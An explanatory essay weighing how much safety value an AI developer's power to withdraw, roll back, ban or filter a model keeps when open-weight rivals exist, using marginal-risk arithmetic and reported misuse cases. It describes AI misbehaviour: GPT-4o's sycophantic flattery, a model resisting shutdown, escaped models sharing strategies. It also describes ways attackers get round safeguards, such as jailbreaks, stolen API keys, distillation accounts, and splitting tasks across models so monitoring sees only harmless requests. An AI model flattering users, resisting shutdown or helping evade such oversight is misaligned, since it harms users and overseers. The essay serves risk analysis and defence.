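# The safety value of one developer's ability to shut down its AI models when comparable open models exist

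## What can a developer shut down, and what does releasing weights give up?

Shutdown capability is a developer's practical power to stop, restrict, roll back or withdraw an AI model once people are using it. A company has this power when it runs the model on its own computers, but gives most of it up if it publishes the model for anyone to download. Several companies now publish models that come close to the best ones their competitors keep private. Some people therefore argue that the power to cut users off may do little to protect the world, since those users can download another model that is about as good. The strength of this argument depends first on what a developer can do to a model it hosts, and how much of that ability it loses by publishing the model.

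### Weights and who holds them

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights, or parameters, which determine its behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different aspects of its input (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Training is expensive, but anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model without repeating that work. The file is easy to copy. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models it published in August 2025 has about 117 billion weights, takes up about 65 gigabytes and fits on a single data-centre chip. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

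The weights of a closed model stay with the developer and the hosts it chooses. Users send text to the model over a network and get text back, either through a chat page or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes what happens between input and output as a hidden procedure, which may involve several models as well as processing before and after them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the weights are the main thing needed to run or alter it. People often call such models "open source", though most releases leave out the training data and much of the code.

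The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a range of release options, from models that a company keeps entirely private to models published with all their data and code. Between these extremes, some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, meaning train it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights.

### The parts of shutdown capability

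Most of the ways a developer can restrict a model are narrower than full shutdown. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early paper on how AI developers should respond to incidents, lists limits on who can use a model, how often they can use it, which features it has and what it can be used for. Full shutdown is the most extreme option it lists. Each of these measures depends on the developer controlling some particular thing.

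To withdraw a model, a developer must control every machine that runs it or have hosts that will follow its instructions. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had directed the company to limit foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models after the government discovered a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The order also covered non-citizens inside the country, including Anthropic employees, and Fortune (2026) described it as the first US use of export controls to halt a commercial model already in wide public use. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it removed both models for everyone, which shows that a full withdrawal is possible even at that scale. The withdrawal went much further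 than the order required, presumably because a developer that does not know its users' nationalities cannot block only foreign nationals.

Rolling back a model to an earlier version is less drastic than shutting it down. The developer needs a stored copy of the earlier version and control over which version answers each request. OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Users do not have to install anything, so a fix reaches all of them, including those who don't want it.

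Banning an account is effective only if users need accounts and the developer has some assurance that a banned person cannot return under another name. *Deployment Corrections* notes that paying customers are fairly easy to identify, while people who reach a model through another company's app are not. To identify those people, the developer depends on the app's maker to check identities and on its willingness to share the data. A developer can also use customer identification to keep a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, and maintain their access while it shuts out everyone else.

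Filters are programs, separate from a model's weights, that read the model's inputs and outputs and block content such as code that appears to be malware. The developer can change them without retraining the model, as long as every request passes through servers it controls. A developer that controls the servers can also cap the number of requests, reduce how much text the model handles at once, or cut off the model's access to tools such as a web browser.

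All of this depends on monitoring, because a developer has no reason to ban an account until it notices the abuse. Monitoring requires traffic to pass through the developer's systems, and it requires staff and software that can pick out the few bad cases without raising too many false alarms. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, describes a case where it worked. OpenAI had given its own staff limited access to a model that could work for long periods on open-ended tasks, and monitoring revealed behaviour that the tests before deployment had missed. In response, the company halted access, studied what had happened, added new tests and then restored limited use.

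These powers are incomplete even for a closed model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that providers have only a narrow view of what customers do with a model, and that customers can override safeguards even on hosted models, through fine-tuning services. Theft of the weights would be worse, since it would leave the developer in roughly the same position as if it had released them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

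### What publication gives up

When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it warned in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune them to get past refusals, and that the company would have no way to add safeguards afterwards or revoke access.

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer fully withdraw the model. It can take down its own download page, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove their copies. Halting downloads can slow a model's spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes delisting as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. But neither the developer nor the hosting sites can remove the copies that people have already saved, and anyone who has one can upload it somewhere else. *Open Technical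 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not have taken back.

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can't make users roll back a faulty version. It can publish a corrected version and hope that this makes the old one obsolete, but the correction works only for those who choose to install it. Companies that want a reliable product probably will, but people who found the fault useful will not.

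There are also no accounts to ban. Some licences forbid certain uses, but enforcement is weak. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite explicit prohibitions in the licence. The developer can release filters alongside the weights, and these help honest companies build safer products and protect against accidents, but anyone running the model can leave them out.

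Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, does remain in a model's weights after release, so the safety of open models depends heavily on it. But further training can remove it cheaply, and even well-meaning users sometimes weaken it accidentally while adapting a model to their needs. Users who lack the skill to remove it can wait for someone else to publish a version without it. Casper reported in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that a quick search of Hugging Face found some 7,000 models that people had explicitly altered to lack safeguards.

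Keeping dangerous material out of the training data resists harmful retraining better than defences that developers add later. Research by the UK AI Security Institute with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found it more than ten times as effective. However, a user can still supply dangerous information when using the model. Developers also have to decide what to leave out before release, so this approach cannot help with a problem that nobody foresaw.

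A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor its use, so it may not find out about a problem. It can look for hints, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models or altered versions that appear in public, but it cannot see most use.

The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, so many people will use them through a hosting company. That company can still ban accounts and filter outputs much as a closed developer can. But the model's developer does not control the host, and a banned customer can take the same weights to another host.

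A developer also has reason to go slowly because it can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't undo the release. Tse and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese developer Z.AI, cite the release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. The developer then offered broader access through an API, and released the full weights only after safety evaluations were complete. It could still have stopped at any point before that last step. Casper also mentions split deployment, where a developer publishes part of a model and keeps some of its layers on its own servers. This would let the developer keep some control over the model's use, but researchers have not yet made it secure and efficient enough to compete.

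### A copy on the customer's own hardware

On-premises deployment falls in between. A closed developer lets its model run on hardware that the customer owns or controls, often because the customer's data must stay on site. Unlike with an anonymous downloader, the developer knows who the customer is and has a contract with it. But the developer may no longer be able to see the traffic or switch the model off.

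How much control the developer keeps depends on the technical arrangement. If the weights sit in a sealed system that the customer cannot read and that must check in with the developer to keep working, the developer has almost as much control as if it hosted the model itself. If the customer holds readable weights on a machine with no outside connection, the developer has little control beyond its contract. This is much like publishing the weights to a single customer, and safety then depends on that customer's security and good faith. *Deployment Corrections* treats such arrangements as a weak point. It advises developers to keep control over access, take particular care where partners hold weights, and include both those partners and computing providers in their emergency plans.

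### The power to stop a model and the model's willingness to be stopped

In writing on AI safety, "shutdown" often also refers to the model's own disposition, meaning whether it would accept being switched off or work against it. This is separate from the developer's power to switch it off. A developer might be able to shut down every copy of a model that tries to evade its monitoring. A model with published weights might stop immediately whenever it is told to, but its developer would still be unable to give that instruction to a million copies on other people's machines. A model's disposition can affect the developer's power, since a model that successfully resisted shutdown would take that power away. But the argument about open rivals concerns the developer's power, and it would arise even if every model accepted being switched off.

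### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

Suppose a town has two fireworks shops, and fireworks injure twenty people there each year. That total is the absolute risk. The owner of one shop wants to know how much of the harm her shop causes. Measured against a baseline of no fireworks at all, adding her shop at its current sales might cause ten injuries a year, since she makes half the sales. If the baseline is a town where only her competitor is open, there might already be eighteen injuries, because most of her customers would be buying from the competitor, and adding her shop would cause two more. Both figures are valid marginal risks, and they differ because they use different baselines.

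In general terms:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline case

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines against which AI companies might measure marginal risk, including human performance on the same task, the state of the world in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their total probability. European transport regulation similarly requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Their concern is with using a competitor's model as the baseline. They observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another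 airline had killed more people.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A model that looks dangerous against a pre-AI baseline can look almost harmless against a post-AI one, and developers do not consistently state which they are using. As part of its testing of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI used a post-AI baseline to assess whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that the release would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model nearly matched a version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had deliberately trained for misuse.

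A post-AI baseline also shifts with each release, because developers measure the next model against a world that already includes the last one. A series of small marginal risks can therefore add up to a large absolute one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise this way without anyone detecting it. Likewise, each shopkeeper in the fireworks town can truthfully report that closing her shop alone would prevent only two injuries, yet the town still has twenty. The claim that shutdown capability is worth little once open rivals exist is a claim about marginal risk, with those rivals' models as the baseline.

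## Why might open rivals make one developer's shutdown capability nearly worthless?

Suppose a closed developer bans a customer for using its model to write malware. The customer can download an open model the same afternoon. If that model is about as good at writing malware, the customer can still break into other people's computers, and the ban has achieved little. Shutting down the closed model would cut off every such customer at once, but they could all download the open one too.

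Open rivals make shutdown capability nearly worthless only if most of the harmful users whom the developer cuts off switch to an open model, and that model serves them nearly as well. Defenders of this argument can add that switching makes these users harder to watch, since the developer can no longer see what they do. Broad restrictions also affect honest customers. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, every legitimate user lost access, while the safety benefit depended on criminals not finding a substitute.

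*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, comes close to this position. It accepts that closed developers can monitor their users and suspend some of them, but warns against relying on paywalls as a main defence against catastrophe. Banks can block suspicious payments, social media platforms can remove content, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons, whichever model a criminal used.

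### The marginal-risk framework behind the argument

The reasoning behind this argument comes from an earlier debate about whether open models were too dangerous to publish. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others proposed judging open models by the risk they add beyond that of closed models or older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the proposal into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were worried about studies that showed an open model giving out dangerous information but did not check whether a web search would find the same information.

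Their method, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security, has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
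6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed how much open image models add to the risk of sexual images faked without the subject's consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. Open models still added considerable risk, because users could adapt them to depict a specific person and share the adapted version with people who had no technical skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was generally not feasible. Taking down the images and the adapted models was more promising.

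They reached a different result for software that searches automatically for security flaws, judging the added risk to be low. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and in early 2024 the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They also checked seven earlier studies of various kinds of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

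Kapoor and colleagues mostly took closed models and older technology as given and looked at how much harm open models add. To judge the value of shutdown capability, we instead take open models as given and look at how much a closed developer's restrictions reduce harm. For faked images, they probably don't reduce it much, since a closed image service that bans a user can't stop that user from running an open model on a laptop.

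The framework's creators warned that it could not settle decisions about release, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. The same limits apply when it is used to assess the value of a shutdown capability. A developer might need to withdraw a model because of an unforeseen danger.

### A simple model

Suppose the users whom a developer cuts off would have used its model to do an amount of harm H, beyond what they could have done without AI. A share s of them switch to an open model, which is e times as effective for their purposes. They still do s × e × H of harm, and the developer has prevented the rest:

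harm prevented = H − s × e × H = (1 − s × e) × H

Without open models to switch to, cutting these users off would have prevented all of H. The capability therefore keeps a fraction 1 − s × e of the value it would otherwise have had. In the fireworks town, the shopkeeper's sales led to ten injuries a year, and closing her shop would have prevented two of them. There, s × e was 0.8, so the closure kept a fifth of its value.

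Suppose 90% of users switch and the open model is 95% as effective. Then s × e is 0.855, and the capability keeps 14.5% of its value. If only half of them switch and the open model is 70% as effective, s × e is 0.35 and the capability keeps 65%. The statement that "many users will switch to a model that is nearly as good" is compatible with both cases, so it is too vague to determine how much value the capability keeps.

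Because s and e are multiplied, both must be high for the capability to be nearly worthless. For it to lose nine tenths of its value, s × e has to reach 0.9. If e is 0.95, almost 95% of the harmful users would have to switch.

However, e can be greater than 1. An open model that is slightly less capable but never refuses may be more useful to a criminal than a closed model that often refuses. If s is 0.9 and e is 1.2, the formula gives −8%, meaning that cutting these users off leads to slightly more harm than letting them keep their access.

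It also matters who switches. Suppose a developer bans 100 people. Ten are skilled and would each do 50 units of harm, while the other 90 would each do one unit, making 590 in total. If all ten skilled users and 40 of the others switch, that is half of the people but 540 of the 590 units of harm, or about 92%. The formula should use the share of harm, which will be higher than the share of people if the most dangerous users are also the most persistent.

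A small fraction of a large harm can still be large. If a group of banned users would have robbed 10,000 people, keeping 14.5% of the capability's value spares 1,450 of them. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had found no evidence of its models giving attackers new offensive capabilities, which suggests that H was modest then. H has probably grown since. Anthropic described a series of break-ins in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), including one where AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

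### Do banned users switch?

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues examined the closely related question of whether a company could relax its safeguards without increasing misuse if an equally capable rival model had weaker ones. They identified three conditions for the total risk to stay the same. Bad actors must know about the rival's risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no extra benefit from using the two models together. They called the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The first two largely determine s, and the third affects e.

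They thought a terrorist might not know which model would be most helpful, and might choose a famous but less capable one. This has become less plausible, at least for hackers. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one of them, a test of finding known security flaws. People planning other kinds of misuse may know less about which model to choose, because there is less public information about what each one can do.

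Switching to an open model can be inexpensive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of running a long simulated cyberattack at the developers' advertised prices. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model.

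But users who want to avoid bans by hosting companies have to run the model themselves. Williams and colleagues expected switching from a closed model to an open one to be relatively costly. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, nearly three times as many as the gpt-oss model that fits on one data-centre chip. Users can rent general-purpose machines from a cloud company, which is easy for an organised group but would probably put off someone acting on impulse.

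OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the best-documented case of harmful users managing without a closed model. In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider operation had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and it ran the Chinese open models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines.

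This case supports the argument by showing that an organisation with hundreds of employees will not abandon a project because one model declines to help. For groups like this, s is probably close to 1. But the case does not show what happens after a ban, because ChatGPT had refused one request and the user still had an account. OpenAI also could not tell whether another model had written the plan or the staff had written it themselves. The campaign achieved very little. The videos OpenAI found had single-digit view counts, and the most popular meme on one art site had 108 views.

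Criminals, however, go to considerable trouble to keep using closed models. Anthropic describes a market in stolen access to Claude, where thieves sell customers' API keys (the codes that let a program use the model on someone's account) through brokers. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. Another criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried, without success, more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

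For these criminals, the easiest replacement for a banned Claude account is another Claude account, so bans are weaker than they look even without open models. The effort they made to regain access to Claude also suggests that open models were not a perfect replacement. But with a stolen key, the victim pays for the computing and the activity appears under the victim's name. Someone who prefers Claude for those reasons might still switch to an open model if Anthropic withdrew Claude altogether.

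State-linked groups do not always choose their own country's models either. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI as saying that another Chinese influence operation had used American AI "rather than Chinese models". OpenAI said it could not determine why. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better English, or its staff were used to ChatGPT.

Nobody has measured how many banned users switch to open models, or how much harm they then do. Developers can't easily find out, because they see only what happens on their own systems. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But skilled attackers may deliberately use open models to avoid such monitoring, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. The study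 therefore leaves out people who had already switched, and its data doesn't include where the banned users went.

Police could gather better evidence by recording which models are on the computers they seize from criminals and when each model first appeared there. Companies that host open models could check whether abuse rose in the days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Until someone gathers such evidence, any value for s is a guess, and it would be wise to use a high value for organised groups and a much lower one for casual users.

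### How well does an open model serve someone who means harm?

In 2026, the safety nonprofit SaferAI compared the open model GLM-5.2 with two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, an article in The Next Web, reported that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind both on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or biology with possible weapons uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

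So for someone who asks openly for help with an attack, GLM-5.2 is the better tool and e is well above 1. But this person was getting hardly any help from Opus 4.7, so banning them would have prevented little harm even without open models. Shutdown capability matters more for people who have found a way around the refusals. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

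Once a user gets past a closed model's refusals, how it compares with an open model depends mostly on capability. The relevant closed models are the ones attackers use, which may not be the newest. Apart from one case of illicit copying, all the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable or Mythos. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the open model GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. An attacker who loses access to a model of that level can therefore download a comparable one.

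The match is closer for some tasks than for others. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular also placed the model's overall hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6, but found the model less reliable. On one set of long challenges, it often completed the early stages of an attack but never the whole attack. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled. CAISI measured it as significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that CAISI wrote itself, so the answers could not have leaked into the training data. For an attack that requires many consecutive steps, e could be well below what the headline comparisons suggest.

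For shorter jobs, an open model may already be good enough. Security fixes for the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update that contains them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 result in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned fixes for six releases into working attacks during that gap, for roughly $1,000 each.

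An attacker who needs one working attack gains little from a model that could produce it faster or more elegantly. For that job e is close to 1, even if closed models score higher on average, so banning the attacker from a closed model would protect few people. The result also means that the finding by Kapoor and colleagues that open models added little risk in this area is out of date. Epoch's result came from researchers, so it doesn't show that criminals are doing the same, but lack of capability is no longer the obstacle.

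Defenders can lower e as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated. He points out in The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He is probably right about hospitals for the next few years, though a well-funded browser maker might keep up.

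A closed developer's restrictions can also limit how good the open alternative becomes. Some developers train models on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. CyberScoop reported Anthropic's allegation that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude Opus for training Qwen, at a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing them would spread the danger further. If distillation substantially improves open models, banning such accounts keeps e lower for every later harmful user. The simple model leaves out this benefit because it treats e as fixed.

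### Using two models together

Williams and colleagues thought their third condition, that combining models brings no extra benefit, was the least likely to hold. They based this on an experiment in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). The researchers split harmful tasks between a capable closed model, which would refuse the harmful parts, and a weaker open model, which would not. On one coding task, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's open Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

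A user who relied on that pair and then lost Claude would have kept only about 7% of their success rate. That would have made e roughly 0.07, so cutting the user off would have kept 93% of its value even though the open model was still available. Combining models helped less when the open model was stronger to begin with. Two Mistral models each succeeded about 25% of the time alone. Adding Claude 3 Opus raised one to 50% and the other to 31%, giving values for e of around 0.5 and 0.8.

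These models are old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to 2026. The figures are also rough, because the team used Claude 3 Opus, one of the models being tested, to write the questions and GPT-4 to judge the answers. Jones and colleagues expected combined misuse to grow as both kinds of model improved. The total harm may well grow, but the closed model's contribution could shrink as open models become able to do the difficult parts themselves.

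More recent evidence comes from real operations. The Chinese campaigner who used ChatGPT to edit reports belonged to an organisation that ran open models for other work. OpenAI says attackers may use different models at different stages. Anthropic reports that the hacktivist with the stolen keys had AI agents check findings from several models. Neither company measured how much combining models helped.

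If combining models still helps as much as it did in 2024, banning accounts and fully withdrawing the model differ in value. A user who carefully divides the work between models sends the closed one only requests that look harmless, so monitoring has little to detect and the developer may never ban the account. Withdrawing the model would cut off that user without the developer having to identify them, but it would also cut off every honest customer.

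## Does the argument hold for accidents and for AI acting on its own?

The argument about open rivals depends on people switching models to do harm, so it is much weaker for accidents. A criminal who loses access to one model looks for another because he still wants to do the harm. But someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain wants good advice. If the answer is dangerously wrong and the developer fixes the model, this person has no reason to seek out another company's chatbot that would still give the wrong answer. When an AI system acts against its developer's wishes, there may be no user to switch models, though rivals' models then matter in a different way.

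### Harm that grows with the number of users

Williams and colleagues treat accidents separately from misuse. Their examples are bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. They expect this kind of harm to grow with the number of people using a risky model. If a company drops its safeguards because a rival has none, some of its own users will be harmed in addition to the rival's.

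Suppose developer A has 100 million users and developer B has 20 million. Every month, each model's advice seriously injures one in a million of its users, or 120 people in total. If A repairs its model, there are 100 fewer injuries a month. This is true whatever B does, even if B's model is as capable as A's and B has published its weights.

This works only if A's users stay with the repaired model. Suppose A instead withdraws its model without replacing it, and 80 million of its users move to B. B's model now injures 100 people a month, so the withdrawal has prevented only 20 injuries. If B's model had been ten times safer than A's, the withdrawal would have prevented 92.

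Even when nobody wants the harm, users can still undermine a full withdrawal by switching to a rival's model. How much they undermine it depends on how often that model goes wrong, and we can learn little about that from evidence that an open model matches a closed one on hacking or mathematics. For most accidents, a developer would do better to repair the model or go back to an earlier version than to withdraw it completely.

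### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

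The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change made users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers an extra reward in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this probably pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

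Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached everyone by Friday. OpenAI monitored its use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host adds to every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time.

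Rival models did almost nothing to reduce the value of this rollback. Nearly all of ChatGPT's users got a less sycophantic assistant within days. The reaction of the test users suggests that some people may have liked the flattery enough to look for it elsewhere, and they could have been harmed by it there even though they weren't seeking harm. Probably few people switched in those few days. The share could be much larger for an app that people use for companionship, where the most dependent users may also be the keenest to keep the version that is bad for them.

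If OpenAI had published the weights of the faulty version, it couldn't have changed the system prompt in other companies' apps or made anyone install a corrected model. Someone who enjoyed the flattery could have kept using the faulty version indefinitely.

However, fewer people would have received the faulty version if they had been running their own copies of the model. People who run their own copy update it when they choose to, and many would still have been using the old version when the complaints began. Because OpenAI hosted the model for all its users, it could end the accident quickly, but it could also expose hundreds of millions of people to a bad update in two days.

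### When one failure is enough

A model might also act against its developer's intent so effectively that people lose control of it. The harm from ordinary accidents adds up, so two flawed chatbots injure more people than one. But if one developer's AI system would kill everyone, a second such system can't add to the death toll. To measure the risk of such catastrophes, we need the probability that at least one happens.

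Suppose there are n developers, and each has the same independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. Each avoids one with probability 1 − p, so all of them avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n. The total risk is therefore:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Now suppose one developer removes its own risk entirely, for example by shutting down a dangerous model before it gets out of control. The remaining n − 1 developers still carry a total risk of 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1). Subtracting this from the original total gives the benefit:

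reduction in risk = (1 − p)^(n−1) − (1 − p)^n = p(1 − p)^(n−1)

A developer's care can reduce the chance of a catastrophe by at most the developer's own chance of causing one, multiplied by the chance that all the others avoid one. If somebody else would have caused a catastrophe anyway, the developer's care makes no difference to whether one happens.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and point out that a second such model could double the risk. The table starts with this example. Its last column compares the benefit with what it would have been if the developer were the only one.

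| Chance per developer (p) | Developers (n) | Total risk | Reduction if one developer removes its risk | Share of the value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.99% | 0.99 points | 99% |
| 10% | 3 | 27.1% | 8.1 points | 81% |
| 10% | 10 | 65.1% | 3.9 points | 39% |
| 80% | 3 | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 4% |

The share in the last column is the chance that all the other developers avoid a catastrophe. For misuse, shutdown capability loses nine tenths of its value if most harmful users switch to a model that serves them nearly as well, which is easy to imagine. For accidents and AI acting on its own, it loses that much only if the other developers have a combined 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. Rivals' models therefore make one company's ability to stop a rogue model pointless only if those rivals will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

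A few people believe something close to this, but even in the bottom row, removing one developer's risk lowers the total by 3.2 percentage points. That is an enormous benefit for one company to provide when the outcome is human extinction, although it still leaves a 96% chance of disaster.

Open models could raise the combined risk from everyone else, because anyone who runs one can make their own mistakes with it. Suppose 1,000 organisations run a powerful open model, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their combined risk is about 63%, so a closed developer that removes its own risk provides only 37% of the safety value it would if the others posed no risk. These figures are invented, and most organisations don't have enough computing power for a model to do that much damage. Still, the example shows how open models could leave one developer's shutdown ability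 with little value even if nobody switches from one model to another.

The formula also assumes that one developer's model does not affect what happens with the others. Williams and colleagues worry that several escaped models could make each other's behaviour worse, or deliberately exchange code and strategies. The formula would then understate the value of stopping one of them. But a developer might believe that its model helps protect the world from less careful companies' models. If it is right, shutting that model down would remove some of that protection, a loss the formula leaves out.

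### Failures that happen together

AI developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text, so their models may fail for the same reasons. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, removing one developer's risk lowers the total from 1.99% to 1%. If their models would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total is 1%, and removing one developer's risk achieves nothing because the other would cause the catastrophe anyway. If each has a 50% chance of failing when the other does, the total is 1.5%, and removing one developer's risk lowers it to 1%.

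This is a better objection to the value of one developer's restraint than the objection that rivals exist. It can hold even if the total risk is low. Its strength depends on how closely failures at different companies coincide, and the evidence on that is indirect.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. A majority vote among five of the programs improved reliability less than half as much as independent failures would have allowed. The paper also cites a finding that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, which is worrying because the most capable models are the ones that could cause a catastrophe.

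The evidence from forecasting seems even stronger. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly.

However, forecasters can have correlated errors without sharing a flaw. If two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, both will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, whichever way it lands. Their errors are perfectly correlated, yet neither has made a mistake. Some of the correlation between the three models must come from events that would have surprised any sensible forecaster. Similarly, programs may fail the same tests partly because those tests are hard.

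*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any claim that models agree too much depends on what researchers assume independence looks like and on which models and questions they choose. It found that changing these choices could drastically change the conclusion.

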